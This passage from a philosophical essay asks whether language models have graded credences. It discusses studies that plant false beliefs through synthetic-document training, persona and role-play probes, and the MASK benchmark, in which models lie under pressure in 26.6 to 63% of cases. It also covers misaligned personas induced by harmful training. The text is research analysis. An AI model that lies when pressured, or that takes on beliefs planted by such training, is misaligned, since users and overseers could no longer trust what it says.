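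However, the models did not seem to weigh the evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced the models' acceptance of only the least plausible claims, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference either. A credence can be real even if it has a bad cause, such as a blow to the head that leaves someone sure it is Tuesday. But these results give no reason to think that training on documents sets credences according to the strength of the evidence.

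*What happens when you train models on false facts* comes closer to measuring graded credences. Its author trained two smaller Llama models on three false claims, including the one about cakes, and used a probe to score claims from 0 to 1 before and after training. For each one, the probe scored the planted claim, 20 related claims that the planted claim should make more likely, and the negations of those related claims. The results for two of the falsehoods were as follows.

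| Planted claim and model | Score for planted claim | Average change in related claims | Average change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking, 3B model | 0.27 to 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking, 8B model | 0.09 to 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Arithmetic varies by place, 3B model | 0.68 to 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic varies by place, 8B model | 0.40 to 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

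If these scores were coherent credences, we could predict the size of the changes. Let *c* be the credence in the planted claim, *a* the credence in a related claim if the planted claim is true, and *b* the credence in it if the planted claim is false. Then

credence in the related claim = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

If training changes only *c*, the related claim should change by (*a* − *b*) times the change in *c*. For cake baking in the 3B model, this requires an average difference between *a* and *b* of about 0.27 / 0.53 = 0.5, which is plausible. In the 8B model it requires a difference of about −0.05, which would mean that the planted claim had almost no bearing on the related claims, even though they were chosen because it does. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should also add up to 1, so the changes in the last two columns should add up to 0. In every row, their sum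 differs from 0 by at least 0.07.

The scores may not be credences. Before any training on a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet, the 3B model's score for it was already 0.94. Training on false claims also brought the scores for ordinary true and false statements closer together, but in the 8B model, training on mathematics texts did so almost as much. The study shows that planting a claim can move a graded measure, and sometimes moves the scores for related claims in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the measure is the model's degree of confidence.

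### Varying the evidence

A more decisive experiment would vary the strength of the evidence in the training documents, as the proposed test with independent witnesses does in the prompt. Researchers could invent a town and its vote on building a bridge, choosing a story that the original model considers about as likely to be true as false. They would then train several copies of the model on equal numbers of documents, so that each copy sees the same amount of repetition.

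Every report in the first copy's documents that the vote passed would come from a single journalist, whose record makes such a report four times as likely if the vote passed as if it failed. The second copy's documents would contain reports from three independent journalists, each as reliable as the first. The third copy's documents would contain one such journalist's report that the vote passed and another's that it failed. The ideal credences that the vote passed are 0.80, 0.98 and 0.50, respectively. No document should contain a percentage or a word like "probably", because the model could learn to repeat it.

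The researchers would ask each copy how confident it is that the vote passed, have it advise a user on how much to pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if it did, and apply a probe trained on other subjects to its activations. If a single credence determines all three measures, the first copy should state about 80%, recommend paying up to 80 cents, and have a probe score between the other two copies' scores. If training only strengthens a habit of saying that the vote passed, the first and second copies should give similar results, since they were trained on the same number of affirmations.

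Notices and sources had so little effect on Slocum and colleagues' models that the first two copies might well turn out the same. That would show that the effect of training on documents doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence in them, but the models could still have graded credences that depend on something cruder, such as the share of documents in which the vote passes. Researchers could test this by varying that share from 10% to 90% and checking whether stated confidence, ticket prices and activations rise together.

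They should also test related claims, such as that the town now has a bridge, against the formula above. This requires the model's conditional credences from before the training. Dies and colleagues' main method for estimating these is unsuitable because it doesn't allow evidence to raise a claim's score above its starting point. Their second method would be better because, like ordinary conditional probability, it leaves out cases in which a conditional statement is neither true nor false. If stated confidence rose with the share of documents while ticket prices and related claims did not change, the training would have taught the model how to talk about the vote without giving it a credence that the vote passed.

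## Models that play a character

Slocum and colleagues could tell pretence from acceptance because a model told to pretend gave up the false claim more easily than one that had accepted it. Users frequently ask chatbots to pretend, often by giving them a character to play. Suppose a user tells a model to answer as a modern physician and asks how likely it is that bloodletting cures fevers, and the model answers 2%. In another conversation, the user tells the same model to answer as a medieval monk and asks the same question, and it gives 90%.

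Suppose a model gives a 2% probability that bloodletting works in one conversation and 90% in another, where it plays a monk. It may have a credence of about 0.02 both times and conceal it when it plays the monk, or it may have a different credence in each conversation. It may also have no credence about bloodletting, in which case both figures are imitation. The monk's 90% has a Brier penalty of 0.81 if it expresses a credence about bloodletting, but if it is only a line written for the character, it may be good dialogue.

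People who play characters keep their own beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta, who plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons. Her fellow player would explain what she says by citing her wish to keep up the pretence and her beliefs about how the Queen behaves. Roberta isn't lying, because everyone at the table knows she is playing. A model that plays a monk could be like Roberta only if something with its own beliefs is playing the part.

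### Shanahan's case against belief

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, denies that a bare language model (the network's design and trained weights) has any beliefs. Such a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is true of the real world and the second only of a novel, but in both cases the model estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan concludes that a model can register that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is, and that it contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

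A chatbot is more than a bare model. In Shanahan's example, the developer adds hidden text before the user's question to introduce a conversation between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the model then writes the agent's lines. So the ordinary assistant is also a character, like the physician and the monk. Shanahan and two colleagues developed this idea in 2023, arguing that we should understand what chatbots say as role play.

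Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though a simple question-answering system has none. A believer must be able to revise its beliefs in response to evidence from the world, and some additions to a language model bring it closer to this. One is a tool for consulting a source such as Wikipedia, combined with a way of correcting the model's weights. Another is vision. Shanahan imagines a system that makes guesses about an image, checks them, and retrains itself not to repeat the wrong ones, and says it would be less problematic to speak of beliefs in that case. Most systems that accepted images in 2022 did not check their guesses and retrain themselves in this way, and might say "dog" because of a kennel in the picture.

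A body might also strengthen the case that a system has beliefs, depending on how the system uses it. In a robot called SayCan, a language model suggested actions such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which actions were possible. Shanahan still hesitated to say that such a robot had beliefs, because it used language for so little. Chatbots that search the web and accept images have since become common, so fewer chatbots resemble the simple system Shanahan had in mind, but this doesn't affect the argument about the bare model.

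Shanahan thinks post-training doesn't affect this much either. The model's task is still to find likely words, but now ones that human raters would approve of.

### What the training goal settles

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what its training rewarded, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans track the truth about some subjects because doing so helped them survive and reproduce.

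The reply refutes the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. It doesn't show that any model has beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to the possibility that none does. It also doesn't address Shanahan's other requirement, since a network could store accurate information about bloodletting and still be unable to check it against anything.

The reply doesn't help much with the monk either. Predicting the monk's lines, like predicting posts on the flat-Earth forum, takes accurate information about what such people say, whether or not what they say is true. So the usefulness of truth gives no reason to expect the network to have a single credence about bloodletting that it uses whichever character is speaking.

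At this point it matters what "the model" refers to.

### Where a credence could belong

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that language models have at least "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. He rejects the simplest answer to what has the credences, which is that they belong to the weights, the same for the physician and the monk. The weights don't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to takes in what we tell it. The same weights also produce very different behaviour in different conversations. One could reply that the weights hold a prior and each conversation produces a posterior, but the model could then express the prior only through some conversation.

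The credence can't easily belong to a piece of hardware, because a company may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore suggests that it belongs to a virtual entity, the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer holds it.

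Chalmers thinks that when a company switches a conversation from one model to another, the same entity continues, because the new model takes over the conversation so far. He calls this entity a thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) disagree in *Where is the Mind?* because the new model can't use the vectors that the old one stored and has to build its own from the transcript. A transformer stores these vectors as it processes each token, and its attention mechanism draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

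Some of what is lost when another model takes over a conversation never appeared in the transcript. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it might have chosen a different rhyme. Similarly, a transcript might contain the word "probably" but not the degree of confidence behind it, so the new model would have to form its own. That is a good reason to say a credence doesn't survive a change of model, even if something else about the conversation does.

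Goldstein and Lederman, who take the interpretationist view, also ascribe beliefs to the model in a single conversation. They predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to want. On this account, the monk is an assistant doing what the user asked. If a user with a real fever asked the monk whether to open a vein, the assistant should stop playing the monk.

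Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values that can reappear across conversations. A persona might count as a separate mind each time it appears, or as one mind wherever the same model adopts it. The candidates give different accounts of the physician and the monk.

| Holder of the credence | Physician and monk in separate conversations | A switch from physician to monk within one conversation |
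|---|---|---|
| The weights | One holder, so at least one answer misreports its credence | The same |
| One conversation | Two holders, which may disagree | One holder, which changes its mind or plays a part |
| A persona within one conversation | Two holders | Two holders if the persona changes, otherwise one |
| A persona across conversations | One holder if the assistant plays both parts | The same |

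*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a list of six ways to draw the boundary, including around a whole lineage of models and around a model together with its tools and situation. Shanahan thinks something close to the last could have beliefs.

### Roles and personas

Beckmann and Butlin's candidates are plausible only if personas have some basis in the network. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation between roles. Reaching 70% took four directions in Gemma 2 27B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles similar to the standard assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

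Long conversations about a model's inner experience can push it away from its assistant character until it says that it is conscious. In one such conversation with Qwen3-32B, Beckmann and Butlin edited the activations the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, moving them about 15% towards the assistant without changing the text. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. The character therefore persisted partly through the stored activations, and the text of the conversation was not enough to restore it.

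A second measurement is a problem for the idea that personas have credences. While the same model read the user's messages, its position along the assistant direction hardly depended on which character it had been playing. So a persona's credences might exist only while the persona is speaking. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the persona continues in the sense that the model is ready to return to it. Similarly, we say that people keep their beliefs while they sleep.

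They also distinguish personas from roles that a persona plays. The assistant and a malicious character that appears after some kinds of harmful training seem to be personas, but Charles Darwin does not, though a model can play him. In an experiment they cite, a model that played Voldemort as an assistant still refused harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. By this standard, a monk produced by one line in a prompt is almost certainly a role. If so, all four views in the table allow that a single holder could play both parts, at least within one conversation.

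Beckmann and Butlin regard the question as unsettled. If a persona is one mind across all conversations, it can be confident of a claim in one conversation and of its negation in another because two users told it different things. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison works less well for credences, because a person's later credence normally takes earlier evidence into account, while the two conversations share no evidence.

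### Statements under pressure

Role play is an obvious case of a model saying things it doesn't believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious cases in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that it makes in order to be believed. Their test has about 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers then use neutral prompts to ask about the same claim three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they count the model as having no belief about the claim.

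Ten models listed in early 2025 contradicted their own neutral answers in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These results show that a chatbot's false statements are not always due to a lack of knowledge.

These results are weaker evidence about belief. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its consistent answer when nobody is pressing it to lie. Someone who accepts Shanahan's account can say that the model plays an assistant under the neutral prompt and a press officer under the pressure prompt. The indirect questions help by showing that the neutral answer fits with the model's other answers, but the assistant might also be a consistent character. The researchers also built the intention to mislead into the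 situations and did not test separately whether the model had it.

The benchmark also ignores degrees of confidence. If a model gives the same answer three times when asked neutrally and the opposite answer under pressure, this counts as a lie whether its credence was 0.55 or 0.99. Because the benchmark leaves out obvious role play, it would not count the monk's 90% as a lie. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what happens when it plays a monk.

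### What changes inside the model

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the experiment closest to the physician and the monk. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus. For each character, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected. They then applied a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

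A prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time but hardly changed its truth representations. Training it on 300 answers written in character raised the score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers presented one of these beliefs as the model's own statement and objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by it 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character.

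This looks like the case of Roberta and her Queen. The network also seems to represent truth separately from what the character would say. A second probe could distinguish, with 95.2% accuracy, falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. But this probe may have detected something less interesting, such as the difference between real historical errors and invented ones.

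More thorough training produced something less like acting. The researchers wrote a description of each character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. After this, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.124. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general, raised the scores of some falsehoods even more, with a rise of 0.28 for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities. So a monk produced by long training may have a credence of 0.9 in bloodletting, even if a prompted monk does not.

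*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes from conversation alone. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. The training data included conversations in which the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so the probe couldn't rely on which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but it scored the false answers to questions about chakras as true.

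In another test, two copies of a model argued in the script about whether they were conscious. The probe's outputs flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on a similar theme, presented as a story, had much less effect on the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues take the results as signs of role play rather than changing beliefs, since it would be odd for a believer to change its mind with every turn. Beckmann and Butlin think the same results suggest that the network represents truth relative to the persona.

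It is unclear why the two experiments differ. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations from statements in the user's message, where the character may be inactive, while Lampinen and colleagues read them from the model's own answers. This may not explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. The choice of questions may matter more. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, so its replies to them changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%. The probe might detect which answer suits the conversation, in some way that the opposite-day examples did not rule out.

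Preferences seem to depend on the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. This direction ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant, but the ranking reversed when a prompt made the character evil. A probe trained on another network's representations of the same text kept the original ranking, so the wording alone does not explain the reversal. The model seems to use the same direction to represent the preferences of whichever character it is playing. It might represent confidence the same way, so finding a single confidence direction in the physician and the monk would not show that they share a credence.

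Another experiment tested whether the assistant itself is only a character the model plays. If the model Qwen3 just predicts what a character called "Qwen3" would say, then documents stating that Qwen3 believes a falsehood should make the model act on it, even if they add that the belief is false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports that training on such documents had a moderate effect when the false belief was harmless and a much smaller one when it could hurt the user. Putting the same information in the prompt had no effect. Predicting a character seems to explain some, but not all, of what the assistant says.

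### Testing for a shared estimate

To find out whether the characters share a credence, researchers need a claim for which neither character has a stock answer. Suppose a prompt describes a village with an outbreak of fever and asks whether the well caused it. Suppose also that the network has a shared credence of 50%, which the physician reports unchanged. The monk suspects a curse, so he divides the odds by four and says 20%. The prompt then adds a report that is four times as likely if the well is to blame as if it is not. The shared credence rises to 80% and the monk's figure to 50%.

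Both characters could respond without sharing anything, because each could work out an answer from the same text. To test whether they share a credence, the researchers would have to copy the supposed credence from the physician's conversation with the report into the monk's conversation without it.

| What the copied state is | What the monk should then say |
|---|---|
| A shared estimate, which each character adjusts | 50% |
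| The confidence of whoever is speaking | 80% |
| Something only the physician's answers depend on | 20% |

If the monk said 50%, the copied state might still be a memory of the report instead of an estimate. Researchers could check by replacing the report with two independent ones, each twice as likely if the well is to blame as if it isn't. Together these justify the same credence of 0.8, so the copied state should have the same effect if it is an estimate.

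In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder propose comparing the degrees of belief they infer for different candidate holders, which requires no access to activations. Researchers could infer a degree of belief for each village from the physician's decisions, such as whether to close the well, and test how well it predicts the monk's decisions. Good predictions would again fit both a shared estimate and two separate calculations from the same evidence. Poor predictions would suggest that each character's confidence is computed afresh, provided that the monk's decisions were consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder found that sampled reasoning also shifts a model's probabilities, so researchers would have to compare the difference between characters with the difference between two runs of the same character.

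### Cappelen and Dever's opposite view

Some philosophers think none of this is needed to show that chatbots have beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another, for example that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief. They conclude that ChatGPT "can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

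Much like Herrmann and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue that a low-level description of a system doesn't exclude a higher-level one, so they reject the objection that ChatGPT is "just" a text predictor. They also argue that a system's poor performance doesn't show that it lacks a capacity, since people reason badly and misremember things but still have beliefs.

The monk is a harder case for Cappelen and Dever than a wrong answer, because it puts their starting observation in doubt. If ChatGPT answers the question about bloodletting when it speaks as the monk, then by their assumptions it believes that bloodletting works, and it believes the opposite when it speaks as the physician. They can reply that ChatGPT is only pretending to answer, as Roberta pretends to be a queen. That reply is sensible, and the results on prompted historical characters support it. But it means that an observer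 must know which answers are sincere before using them to infer what ChatGPT believes. If the village experiment showed that ChatGPT computes each character's confidence afresh, ChatGPT would have no sincere answer to give about the well, only the physician's and the monk's.
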